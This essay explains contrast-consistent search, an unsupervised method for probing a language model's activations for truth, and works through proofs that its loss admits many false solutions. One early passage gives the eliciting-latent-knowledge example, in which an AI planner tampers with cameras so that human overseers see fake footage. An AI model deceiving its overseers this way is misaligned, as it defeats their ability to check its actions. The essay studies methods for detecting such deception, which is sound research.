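# Can truth be identified from consistency alone? Unsupervised truth probes and their degenerate solutions

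## What it means to find truth without labels

An unsupervised truth probe is a small classifier meant to detect whether a statement is true from the inner state of a language model, without being trained on examples marked true or false. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. As it processes a sentence, each of its layers computes long vectors of numbers, called activations. A probe takes an activation as input and predicts some property of the text. Researchers usually train a probe on statements they already know to be true or false, adjusting it until its outputs match those labels. An unsupervised method uses only the activations and an assumption about how truth behaves, for instance that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

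In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned that assumption into a working method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). Most later proofs and experiments are about CCS or something built on it.

### Why do without labels

A model's output is an unreliable guide to the truth. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one rewarded for text that human raters like may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective rather than to a lack of ability, so they do not expect making models larger to fix it on its own.

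People cannot reliably label answers to questions they cannot answer themselves. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) notes that this problem may grow as developers apply models in more complex domains, where human feedback becomes less reliable. The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Suppose developers train a model to predict what a set of cameras will show, then use a planning algorithm to choose actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may then contain the information that the footage is fake, while a person watching it sees nothing wrong and labels the scene as fine. A probe trained on such labels could learn to detect whether a scene looks fine on camera instead of whether it is fine.

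The other reason applies even to easy questions. Labels record what people believe, but a researcher may want to know what the model represents. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that there is no ground truth for what a model knows, as opposed to what people think they know. They use "knowledge" as shorthand for the information about the world that a model's weights encode. Where a model and its labellers disagree, supervised training pulls the probe towards the labellers' answers. Schouten and Bloem (2025) write in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that the one advantage of an unsupervised method is that it does not assume the model's truth-values agree with the human ones.

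Researchers still test unsupervised probes by comparing their answers with human labels, on questions people can already answer. These tests therefore provide little direct evidence about how well the probes work in the cases that motivated the method.

### One question through the method

For the question "Are cats mammals?", CCS first creates two texts, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These form a contrast pair, x⁺ and x⁻, and exactly one of them is true. Any two mutually exclusive answers will work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review. The model then processes each text separately, and the researcher stores one activation for each, by default the one at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) in the last layer.

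The two activations differ in at least two ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest, but the difference in the final word is probably large and very easy to find. A probe that detected only the final word would give confident, opposite values on every pair and would answer "Yes" to every question. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the two halves separately. They subtract the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, then do the same for the "No" texts with their own mean.

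To see why this helps, suppose, with invented numbers, that along one direction in activation space the ending contributes +10 for "Yes" and −10 for "No", while truth contributes +1 and falsehood −1. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true, so it lies at 11, and "Are cats mammals? No" lies at −11. "Are cats reptiles? Yes" is false, so it lies at 9, and "Are cats reptiles? No" lies at −9. The mean of the "Yes" texts is 10 and the mean of the "No" texts is −10. Subtracting each group's mean puts the mammal pair at +1 and −1 and the reptile pair at −1 and +1, which removes the ending's contribution and leaves only that of truth or falsehood.

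The arithmetic is this clean because "Yes" and "No" are the right answer equally often. In an unbalanced dataset, subtracting the means would also remove part of the truth signal. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, which is arguably a small use of labels. They also rescaled the activations, a step they describe as less essential, and Farquhar and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of each half. Real activations are more complicated than the single number in this example, and Farquhar and colleagues think normalization only partly removes the effect of the ending.

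Next comes the probe. It multiplies the normalised activation by a vector of weights θ, adds a constant b, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here φ(x) is the normalised activation. In the invented example, a weight of 2.2 and a constant of 0 give σ(2.2) ≈ 0.9 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and σ(−2.2) ≈ 0.1 for "Are cats mammals? No". Ideally, these values are the probabilities that each text is true.

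This kind of linear probe can only succeed if some direction in the activations separates true from false. Burns and colleagues say the model must be able to judge the input and must actually do so while processing it, and that it is not clear when both conditions hold. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives the assumption some support, pointing to a growing body of findings that pretrained models encode a simple notion of truth linearly. However, that notion is agreement with the majority of examples in the training data, which is not quite what philosophers or engineers would mean by truth.

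To turn two outputs into one answer, CCS averages the output on the "Yes" text with one minus the output on the "No" text:

p̃ = ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

The answer is "Yes" if p̃ is above 0.5 and "No" otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues call this rule the induced classifier. For the cat question, p̃ = ½ (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.9, so the answer is "Yes".

### The loss

So far nothing has determined θ and b. CCS chooses them by minimising a loss, a number that is low when the outputs behave as truth should. For each contrast pair the loss has two terms:

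consistency term = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence term = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation must. The confidence term is small when at least one of the two outputs is close to 0. CCS adds the two terms and averages the sum over all pairs.

| Output on "Yes" text | Output on "No" text | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
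|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 1.13 |

A probe that answered 0.5 to both halves of every pair would be perfectly consistent but useless. It would be optimal under the consistency term alone, which is the reason Burns and colleagues give for adding the confidence term. The confidence term alone would not be enough either, since a probe could bring it to zero by calling both halves of every pair false. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 amount to asserting both a statement and its denial, and they produce a much higher loss than 0.5 and 0.5.

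The original confidence term has a small bias. Outputs of 1 and 1 are as contradictory as outputs of 0 and 0, but the loss is 2 for the first pair and only 1 for the second. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this with a symmetric version, which squares the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). With this version, the loss in the last row of the table is 0.50 and the other rows don't change.

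Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the average loss. Burns and colleagues repeat this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. This procedure uses no labels, but outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 would give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1, so the loss does not determine which side is "true".

The confidence term contributes more to the probe's accuracy than the consistency term, which is not what their motivation suggests. Schouten and Bloem removed each term in turn and trained probes on Llama-2-7b, an open model from 2023, with thirty random starts per dataset. On statements about cities, average accuracy was 99% with the full loss, 98% with the confidence term alone and 70% with the consistency term alone. On film reviews, the figures were 87%, 81% and 60%. To test whether the consistency-only probes did worse because they had collapsed into answering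 0.5, Schouten and Bloem blocked both routes to that collapse by fixing the length of the weight vector and discarding directions in which the training activations do not vary. With both changes, the average accuracy of the consistency-only probes rose from 64% to 74% on one of the five datasets and fell by two to seven points on the other four, so it stayed far below that of the full loss.

Their explanation is that the confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Where the activations barely vary, the outputs of a pair add up to roughly 1 simply because both are near 0.5. Consistency is therefore informative only relative to how much the activations vary along the same direction. The mathematics seems right to me, and it implies that part of what looked like a search for consistency is a search for the most salient feature, meaning whatever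 separates the activations most strongly. The full method is also unreliable on some datasets. On RTE, a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the same probes averaged 54%, barely above chance.

In 2022 Burns and colleagues reported that CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Those models are old now, and the figures matter mainly because they showed that unlabelled activations could yield better-than-chance answers.

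### The hope, and what it would take to justify it

The case for CCS is that truth satisfies negation consistency, and Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to do so. This expectation has some basis. A probe that detects whether a question mentions an animal might output 0.9 for both halves of the cat pair, since both mention one, and its loss would be high. The halves also share their topic, length and style, so probes for those features would fail in the same way. If truth were almost the only feature that flips when the answer flips, searching for such features would find it. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still holds that a CCS probe's output can be interpreted as the model's internal estimate of truth.

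Whether the hope is justified depends on whether truth is identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, or up to a specified ambiguity. If two different answers would fit even unlimited data equally well, the quantity is not identifiable, and collecting more of the same data will not help.

For example, suppose someone has a bag with two kinds of coin, each with its own unknown bias. She draws a coin, tosses it twice, writes down the number of heads, puts it back and starts again. If half the coins land heads 30% of the time and the other half 70%, then in the long run she records two heads in 29% of draws, one head in 42% and none in 29%. If instead 80% of the coins land heads 40% of the time and the other 20% land heads 90% of the time, the long-run record is the same, so she can't tell which of these bags she has, however many times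 she draws.

*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018), a survey chapter in statistics, gives the general reason. Two tosses can produce zero, one or two heads, and the frequencies of these outcomes must add up to 1, so there are only two independent numbers from which to estimate three unknowns (the two biases and the share of each kind). Three tosses per draw are enough. In the example, three heads would occur in 18.5% of draws from the first bag and 19.7% from the second. The chapter also reports a simulation with 500 tosses, split into either 250 draws of two or 100 draws of five. The estimates clustered around the true biases, 0.269 and 0.818, with five tosses per draw, but spread over a range of wrong pairs with two.

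Even with five tosses, the estimates also gathered around 0.818 and 0.269, the same biases in reverse order. If we call one kind of coin A and the other B, we need information beyond the tosses to tell which has which bias. Zhang and Martinez (2025) encounter the same swap in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* when they estimate the error rates of a language model that grades answers. They remove it by assuming that the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and show that some labelled items can replace this assumption. If the assumption is false and there are no labels, their method returns the swapped values.

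CCS searches for a labelling, an assignment of yes or no to every question in the dataset, and the true answers are one labelling among many. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can reach the lowest loss, which puts CCS closer to the two-toss experiment than to the five-toss experiment. It would resemble the five-toss experiment if only the true labelling and its exact reverse could reach the lowest loss, because one further piece of information would then be enough to choose between them. More questions of the same kind do not break the tie among all these features, so something else has to be added to consistency before truth is the only solution left.

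## The proof that any yes/no feature can minimise the loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about CCS. The first is that any yes/no feature can reach the lowest loss. The second is that any probe, whatever its loss, can be changed to give any other set of answers with the same loss. Both proofs need only school algebra.

### A perfect probe for an irrelevant feature

Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It could be the true answers, with 1 for "Yes", but it could also be whether the question begins with a vowel, or the results of a series of coin tosses. Theorem 1 concerns the probe that outputs h on the "Yes" text and the opposite on the "No" text:

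p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

Substituting these outputs into the two terms of the loss gives

consistency term = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

confidence term = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

The first line would hold for any number h(q). The second holds because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the brackets is always 0. Both terms are squares, which means that no probe can have a loss below zero, and this probe is therefore optimal. Its answers come from the usual average:

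p̃ = ½ [h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q)

The induced classifier answers "Yes" wherever h is 1 and "No" wherever h is 0. Here is the result for four questions when h is "begins with a vowel":

| Question | h | Output on "Yes" text | Output on "No" text | Loss | Probe's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
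| Can penguins fly? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| Does ice float on water? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |

For the Paris question, the probe assigns a probability of 1 to Paris being in Spain and 0 to Paris not being in Spain. This is wrong, but the consistency term is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the confidence term is min{1, 0}² = 0. The probe gets two of the four questions right, as guessing would on average, and its loss is the same as that of a probe that gets all four right.

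This is consistent with the earlier point that a probe for something both halves share, such as their topic, would have a high loss. A probe that output 1 on both halves of every vowel question would have a loss of 2 on each of those questions. The probe in Theorem 1 instead combines the vowel with the final word. It outputs 1 when a vowel question ends in "Yes" or a consonant question ends in "No", and 0 otherwise. The two halves get different outputs because their final words differ, and the vowel determines which half gets the 1. Any property that the halves share can be combined with the final word in this way. If h is 1 for every question, the probe detects only the final word, which is what Burns and colleagues tried to rule out by normalising the two halves separately.

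A real CCS probe can't reach a loss of zero, because the sigmoid function never outputs exactly 0 or 1. It can get arbitrarily close (outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001), and the same limit applies to a probe for the true answers.

### Why the confidence term has to be symmetric

Theorem 2 relies on replacing p with 1 − p on both halves of a pair. This reverses the answer to the question, but the loss is guaranteed to stay the same only if the confidence term is symmetric.

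Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the bias of the original term with an example that they credit to Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023). Suppose a probe has to give the same output k on every text. Its original loss is then

(2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1

The loss for a constant output k is lowest at k = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. A constant output of 0.6 is just as far from 0.5 and just as uninformative, but its loss is 0.4. Under the symmetric version of the loss, both outputs give 0.2.

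The correction makes less difference to the argument than one might expect. A little algebra shows that, under the original loss, flipping a pair lowers its loss by

(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1) × (1 − |p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)|)

The first factor is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, and the second is close to zero when one output is near 1 and the other near 0. For the consistent, confident probes that CCS aims to find, flipping therefore changes the loss little or not at all under either version of the loss. When flipping does change the loss, the loss is lower for whichever pair of outputs, original or flipped, adds up to less than 1, and that has no bearing on which answer is true. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* still uses the original term. Theorem 1 applies unchanged to its loss, and Theorem 2 applies apart from this difference in loss after flipping.

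### Changing the answers without changing the loss

To write down a flip that affects some questions and not others, Farquhar and colleagues use a continuous form of "exclusive or":

a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

When a and b are each 0 or 1, the formula gives the ordinary exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The formula also works when a is a probability. Setting b = 0 gives a ⊕ 0 = a, so an output of 0.9 stays at 0.9. Setting b = 1 gives a ⊕ 1 = 1 − a, so 0.9 becomes 0.1.

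The proof uses the following lemma. For any probe p and any rule h, let p′ = p ⊕ h(q) on both halves of each pair. Then p′ has the same loss as p and gives the same answers, except that they are reversed wherever h(q) = 1.

Where h(q) = 0, the outputs stay the same, so there is nothing to prove. Where h(q) = 1, every output p becomes 1 − p. The new consistency term is

[(1 − p(x⁺)) − (1 − (1 − p(x⁻)))]² = [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

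The last step reverses the sign inside the brackets, which doesn't affect the square, and the result is the old consistency term. For the symmetric confidence term, the flip turns p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) into the same four numbers in a different order, so the smallest of them is the same as before. That leaves the answer. The new average is

½ [(1 − p(x⁺)) + p(x⁻)] = 1 − ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))] = 1 − p̃

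An average above 0.5 becomes one below 0.5 and vice versa, which reverses the answer.

The published proof doesn't cover one small exception. If the probe gives both halves of a contrast pair the same output, p̃ and 1 − p̃ are both exactly 0.5. CCS answers "Yes" only above 0.5, so the answer is "No" both before and after the flip. A probe with a constant output therefore answers "No" to everything, flipped or not. This doesn't matter in practice, because a tiny change to the outputs breaks the tie and changes the loss by a correspondingly tiny amount.

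Theorem 2 follows. Let f be the current answers, written as 1s and 0s, and let g be any other set of answers. Let h = f ⊕ g, which is 1 wherever the two disagree. Flipping the probe on those questions gives the answers f ⊕ (f ⊕ g) = g, and by the lemma the loss is unchanged.

The next table applies this to a probe that answers all four questions correctly, using invented outputs. The target g is again "begins with a vowel". The probe's answers differ from g on Paris and ice, so those are the two pairs to flip.

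| Question | Outputs before ("Yes", "No") | Answer before | Outputs after ("Yes", "No") | Answer after | Loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.9, 0.1 | Yes | 0.9, 0.1 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0.2, 0.7 | No | 0.8, 0.3 | Yes | 0.05 |
| Can penguins fly? | 0.1, 0.8 | No | 0.1, 0.8 | No | 0.02 |
| Does ice float on water? | 0.7, 0.2 | Yes | 0.3, 0.8 | No | 0.05 |

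The accuracy falls from four out of four to two out of four while the average loss stays at 0.0325.

Theorem 2 holds at every level of loss, so it covers imperfect probes, which are the only ones training produces. Theorem 1 alone leaves open the possibility that truth has an advantage among them. Theorem 2 applies even to very poor probes. Roger found that CCS probes are sometimes so overconfident and inconsistent on test questions that their loss exceeds that of always predicting a constant probability.

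### The symmetry behind both theorems

CCS computes each pair's loss from that pair's two outputs, then averages over the pairs. No term compares the answers to different questions. Since flipping a pair leaves its loss unchanged, flipping any subset of the pairs doesn't change the average.

One can flip the answers in each pair independently without changing the CCS loss. This is a much greater freedom than the sign ambiguity, in which a labelling and its exact reverse score equally. If that were the only ambiguity, knowing that cats are mammals would settle every other answer, but under the CCS loss it settles only the question about cats and leaves those about Paris, penguins and ice open. Adding more questions doesn't help, because one can flip each new pair independently too.

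Removing this freedom requires linking the answers to different questions. A loss term that compared them could do this, but CCS has no such term. Its only link is the probe, which uses the same weights θ and constant b for every text. Changing the weights to flip the answer about Paris will usually change the outputs for penguins too. The theorems ignore this constraint because they let p take any value on each text.

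The restriction to linear probes is therefore essential. If every text has different activations, a sufficiently flexible probe, such as a large neural network, could assign each text whatever output Theorem 1 requires. A more powerful probe could fit more false labellings, and the loss could not be used to detect them.

### Can a linear probe express the false solutions?

Farquhar and colleagues state that their theorems prove only that the optimal probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them.

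The vowel example shows how expressing them could fail. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first, e, is +1 if the text ends in "Yes" and −1 if it ends in "No". The second, v, is +1 for a vowel question and −1 for a consonant question. Before the sigmoid, a linear probe computes a score of the form αe + βv + c. To reproduce the vowel classifier with low loss, the score must be positive when e and v have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. Adding the two scores that must be positive gives

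(α + β + c) + (−α − β + c) = 2c

so c must be positive. Adding the two that must be negative also gives 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both requirements.

If the activations also contained a third number equal to the product e × v, the task would be trivial, since the probe could use that number alone. Normalisation would not remove it. Among the "Yes" texts the product equals v, which averages zero if vowel and consonant questions are equally common, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. The same holds for the "No" texts.

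A linear probe can therefore express a given false solution only if the model represents the required combination of features. The same condition applies to truth, because whether "Are cats mammals? No" is true depends on both its ending and the correct answer to the question.

A defender of CCS can reply that whether a statement is true is obviously useful for predicting text, while an arbitrary match between the first letter of a question and the last word of the answer is not. The theorems cover every possible rule, including rules that correspond to nothing in the model, so they do not refute the claim of Burns and colleagues, which was only about features "in a language model". They do show that a low loss is not in itself a reason to think a probe has found truth.

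Sam Marks, who has studied how language models represent truth, considered it very implausible that models represent such arbitrary combinations. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes the experiments he ran to show that Rohin Shah, who co-authored the theorems, was wrong. He took 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of these texts and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes, with labels, on activations from LLaMA-2-13B, a larger version of Llama-2-7b. One feature he tested was whether the text either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. He could think of no reason for a model to compute this, but the probes identified it on held-out statements with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, as they did every other such combination he tried.

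Marks also subtracted the means of the negated and unnegated statements separately, much as CCS does with its "Yes" and "No" texts. A linear probe could then no longer detect whether a statement contained "not", but it could still detect the combination of "not" with "Alice". This makes it hard to dismiss false solutions on the grounds that linear probes can't express them.

Marks trained his probes with labels, however, so his experiment shows that the information is available but not whether CCS would ever select it. The combination was also much less salient than its parts. When he ranked the directions in activation space by how much the activations varied along them, "not" appeared on the first and "Alice" on the third, but their combination only began to appear on the sixth. The result also may not carry over fully to other models. A commenter who tried something similar with a different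 model and dataset reported over 90% accuracy for the separate features but at most 75% for the combination, and called the result preliminary.

### What is left to decide between them

If the loss can't separate truth from the other solutions, which one training finds depends on inductive biases, meaning everything apart from the loss that makes some solutions more likely than others. Farquhar and colleagues mention the wording of the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model, and they know of no robust argument that any of these favours knowledge. They conclude that the reasoning behind the loss can't justify confidence in CCS. The method may still work because of these biases, but experiments would have to show that.

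All machine learning depends on inductive biases, but CCS depends on them more heavily than training with labels does. Labelled training data doesn't guarantee that a probe will extend correctly to new questions, but all probes that fit the labels perfectly agree on the training questions. Two CCS probes with the same loss can disagree on every training question, so the biases have to determine the answers to those questions as well as how the probe generalises.

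*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the bias that CCS needs, which is an implicit assumption that knowledge is the most salient feature left after normalisation has removed the effect of the ending. This assumption about models and datasets can be false, as Farquhar and colleagues showed by adding irrelevant words and opinions to the prompts.

Salience may also offer CCS some protection. In his exchange with Shah, Marks said that he would feel better about CCS if the arbitrary combinations did not matter in practice. Shah agreed that they are probably not very salient. He worries more about features such as "true according to Alice". Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features. Each would give a statement and its negation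 opposite values, just as truth does. Restricting the search to features that the model actually represents would therefore exclude "begins with a vowel" more easily than it would exclude other people's beliefs.

Marks thought that false solutions of this kind might be manageable, but that arbitrary combinations of features would not be. Shah was less hopeful. He likes both linear probes and contrast pairs, but said he would almost always train the probes with labels, because he sees no strong reason to expect unsupervised methods to work better. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues were over 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to directly help alignment strategies. They were 70% confident that the same is true of the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency, which could use requirements that these two theorems don't cover.

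## How many false solutions a linear probe can reach

Farquhar and colleagues prove that false solutions exist, but not how many of them a linear probe could express. That depends on the number of questions, the dimension of the activations and which features the model represents.

### If the probe can output anything

Each question has two possible answers, so N questions have 2^N labellings. A probe that can output any value on any text can reach the lowest loss with any of them. Ten questions have 1,024 optimal labellings, and a hundred have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. In each case, only one labelling is true.

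Nearly all of these labellings are about as accurate as tossing a coin. With 100 questions, only about 1 labelling in 25,000 gets 70 or more right. If CCS picked an optimal labelling at random, it would almost never reach the 71% that Burns and colleagues reported. Something besides the loss must have favoured accurate labellings, possibly the restriction to linear probes.

### What linearity excludes when activations are long

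The following derivation does not come from a published source, but it uses only linear algebra. It shows that, when there are few enough questions, requiring the probe to be linear rules out only two labellings.

Let zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ be the activations of the "Yes" and "No" halves of pair i after CCS has subtracted each group's mean, and let d be their dimension. The subtraction makes the N activations in each group sum to zero. The first N − 1 activations in each group therefore determine the last one, so at most 2(N − 1) activations can vary independently.

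Suppose the original activations are in general position, meaning that the only linear relations among them are those forced by their number and dimension. If d is at least 2(N − 1), exactly 2(N − 1) of the activations are linearly independent after the subtraction. The weights θ can therefore be chosen to give these independent activations any scores. Across all the activations, the only restriction is that the scores θ · zᵢ⁺ must sum to zero over the "Yes" texts, and likewise for the "No" texts.

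Take any target labelling with k yeses and N − k noes, where k is neither 0 nor N, and choose these scores:

θ · zᵢ⁺ = 1/k if the target answer is "Yes", and −1/(N − k) if it is "No"

θ · zᵢ⁻ = −θ · zᵢ⁺

In total, the yeses add +1 to the sum for the "Yes" texts and the noes add −1, so the restriction holds. With the constant b set to 0, the two outputs of each pair are σ(s) and σ(−s), which add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. Multiplying θ by a large number c moves one output towards 1 and the other towards 0, so the confidence term also approaches zero. For three questions with the target Yes, No, No, the "Yes" texts score 1, −½ and −½ before this scaling, and with c = 10 the average loss is about 0.00003.

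The construction fails only for the two constant labellings. CCS answers "Yes" when the output on the "Yes" text is higher than the output on the "No" text, which happens exactly when θ · zᵢ⁺ > θ · zᵢ⁻. If this held for every question, the sum of θ · zᵢ⁺ over all questions would be greater than the sum of θ · zᵢ⁻, but both sums are zero. No linear probe can therefore answer "Yes" to every training question. By the same argument, a linear probe can answer "No" to every training question only if it gives both texts in each pair the same output, and then its loss is at least 0.2.

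That leaves 2^N − 2 labellings with a loss as close to zero as one likes. Each activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough for 2,561 pairs. The dataset in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* had 1,500 statements with their negations, so it would need only 2,998 dimensions. A linear probe could in principle fit more than 10⁴⁵¹ labellings of that dataset.

Reaching all of them is harder in practice. Activations typically vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others, and a probe needs enormous weights to rely on the directions with little variation. The CCS code that Fabien Roger used for *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* penalises large weights slightly and stops training after a limited number of steps. Both favour labellings that follow the directions with more variation.

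### Larger datasets

Once there are more questions than dimensions, linearity excludes much more. The answer to question i depends only on the sign of θ · (zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻), so each labelling that a linear probe can produce corresponds to a way of dividing the N difference vectors with a flat boundary through the origin. Thomas Cover published a formula for the number of such divisions in 1965. For N vectors in general position in d dimensions, it is

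2 · Σ C(N − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N − 1. Ten vectors in two dimensions give 2 × (1 + 9) = 20. One can check this by picturing ten arrows on a sheet of paper with a line through their common starting point. As the line turns through a full circle, it passes each arrow twice, and each time one answer changes.

| Dimensions d | Labellings of 10 questions that a linear probe can produce | Share of all 1,024 |
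|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2% |
| 3 | 92 | 9% |
| 5 | 512 | 50% |
| 7 | 932 | 91% |
| 9 | 1,022 | 99.8% |

The last row agrees with the derivation above, since only the two constant labellings are missing. The share is exactly half when there are twice as many questions as dimensions, and for large d it drops steeply beyond that point.

Cover's formula is only a guide for CCS. It counts every labelling that a probe can produce at any loss, even if the probe's two outputs are 0.51 and 0.50. A low loss requires every output to be close to 0 or 1, and a probe can achieve this for fewer labellings. Real activations are also not in general position, which can only reduce the count.

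Even so, the number of labellings a linear probe can fit may be very large. Activations in UnifiedQA, one of the models Roger studied, have 1,024 dimensions. With 3,072 questions, Cover's formula implies that a probe can fit roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷ of the possible labellings, which is still more than 2^2,800 of them. Extra questions make it very unlikely that a probe can fit a labelling chosen by coin tosses, but they don't rule out a labelling that follows something the model represents.

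### Memorised labellings and represented features

A probe that fits a labelling only because it has enough dimensions has memorised that labelling. It fails on new questions because nothing in its weights makes it score the two halves of a new pair in opposite ways. If its outputs on new texts are confident but effectively random, it gives both halves the same answer in half of the new pairs. Its average loss over all new pairs is then 0.75 under the original formula, compared with 0.2 for a probe that outputs 0.4 on everything. Measuring this loss requires no labels, so held-out questions provide an unsupervised test for memorisation.

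The high test losses that Roger found are a sign of overfitting. Removing the penalty on large weights made these losses much higher and lowered accuracy somewhat. He recommends using more data or a stronger penalty. Accuracy nevertheless stayed high because the probes were usually more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so they had evidently also learned something general.

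Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, replied that the difference between training and test questions matters less for an unsupervised method, since researchers can always add the questions they care about to the training set. That is true, but it doesn't prevent memorisation. If there are few questions relative to the number of dimensions, a probe can fit almost any answers to the training questions, including the added ones.

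By contrast, if a model computes some feature of every text it reads and stores it along a fixed direction, a probe that uses this direction will have low loss on new questions too. This holds whether the feature is truth or a distractor, so testing on held-out questions doesn't show which one the probe found. Such distractors are the false solutions that matter most for CCS, and their number depends on the model rather than on N and d.

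### Why a distractor has to combine with the answer

Farquhar and colleagues reported that CCS sometimes learned an irrelevant word that appeared in both halves of a pair. Sam Marks objected that this seemed impossible, because a probe for the word would have a high loss. Rohin Shah replied that the probe had learned the exclusive-or of the word and the appended answer, just as the vowel probe combines the vowel with the final word.

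A simplified version of the derivation in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* shows why no other explanation is available. As in the vowel example, e is +1 for "Yes" texts and −1 for "No" texts, and v is +1 or −1 depending on the distractor. Let a be +1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". A text is true when e and a match, so its truth value is the product ea. Likewise, ev is the exclusive-or of the ending and the distractor, written with +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Suppose the model adds up one vector for each feature:

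φ = eE + vV + evX + eaT + eavW + (whatever else the two halves share)

Subtracting the activation of the "No" text from that of the "Yes" text gives

φ⁺ − φ⁻ = 2(E + vX + aT + avW)

V cancels, along with everything else the halves share. If v and a are balanced and independent, subtracting the group means also removes E, which leaves 2(vX + aT + avW). A linear probe's answers depend only on this difference. If X is zero, no direction in the difference carries the distractor by itself, so no linear probe can reproduce the distractor as its answers. If X is not zero, a linear probe can reproduce the distractor in the same way as truth, and the longest of X, T and W is the most salient.

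Shah points out that truth in a contrast pair is also an exclusive-or, so we can't get rid of the false solutions by forbidding the probe to use exclusive-ors.

*Cluster-norm*, however, removes X without labels. It averages the two halves of each pair, which keeps V but cancels every term containing e, including truth. It then groups the pairs by these averages and subtracts the means separately within each group. Since v is constant within a group, the subtraction removes vX along with E. This raised the average accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% for Mistral-7B on film reviews followed by one of two random words, while a probe trained with labels reached 94%. The improvement is good evidence that such combinations had misled the probes. But the procedure does not remove the term avW, and a probe that follows that term is wrong on half the questions.

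### Do models represent such combinations?

Shah's claim about the experiment was therefore that language models store the exclusive-or of two features along a direction of its own. He suggested that they might do this because it would be convenient for later layers, which could then get any yes/no function of the two features from a linear readout. There are sixteen such functions, because two yes/no features have four combinations of values. If a model stores only the two features, a linear readout can express fourteen of the functions, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. Shah guessed that models commonly store the exclusive-or, but he did not claim that they do so for every pair of features.

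Marks doubted this for two reasons. One concerns ordinary probes trained with labels. Suppose a probe learns to detect feature A from texts in which feature B is always absent. On these texts, A and "A or B but not both" are identical, so the probe will rely on them equally if they are equally salient. On texts where B is present, they disagree, and the probe's accuracy should fall to about 50%. But probes often work on new kinds of text. Marks's own truth probe, trained on statements labelled "Alice:", worked well on those labelled "Bob:".

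His other reason was the number of features. If models store the exclusive-or of every pair of features they represent, they must also store exclusive-ors of those exclusive-ors, so n features become 2^n − 1. A hundred features would become about 10³⁰, far more than a model could compute separately.

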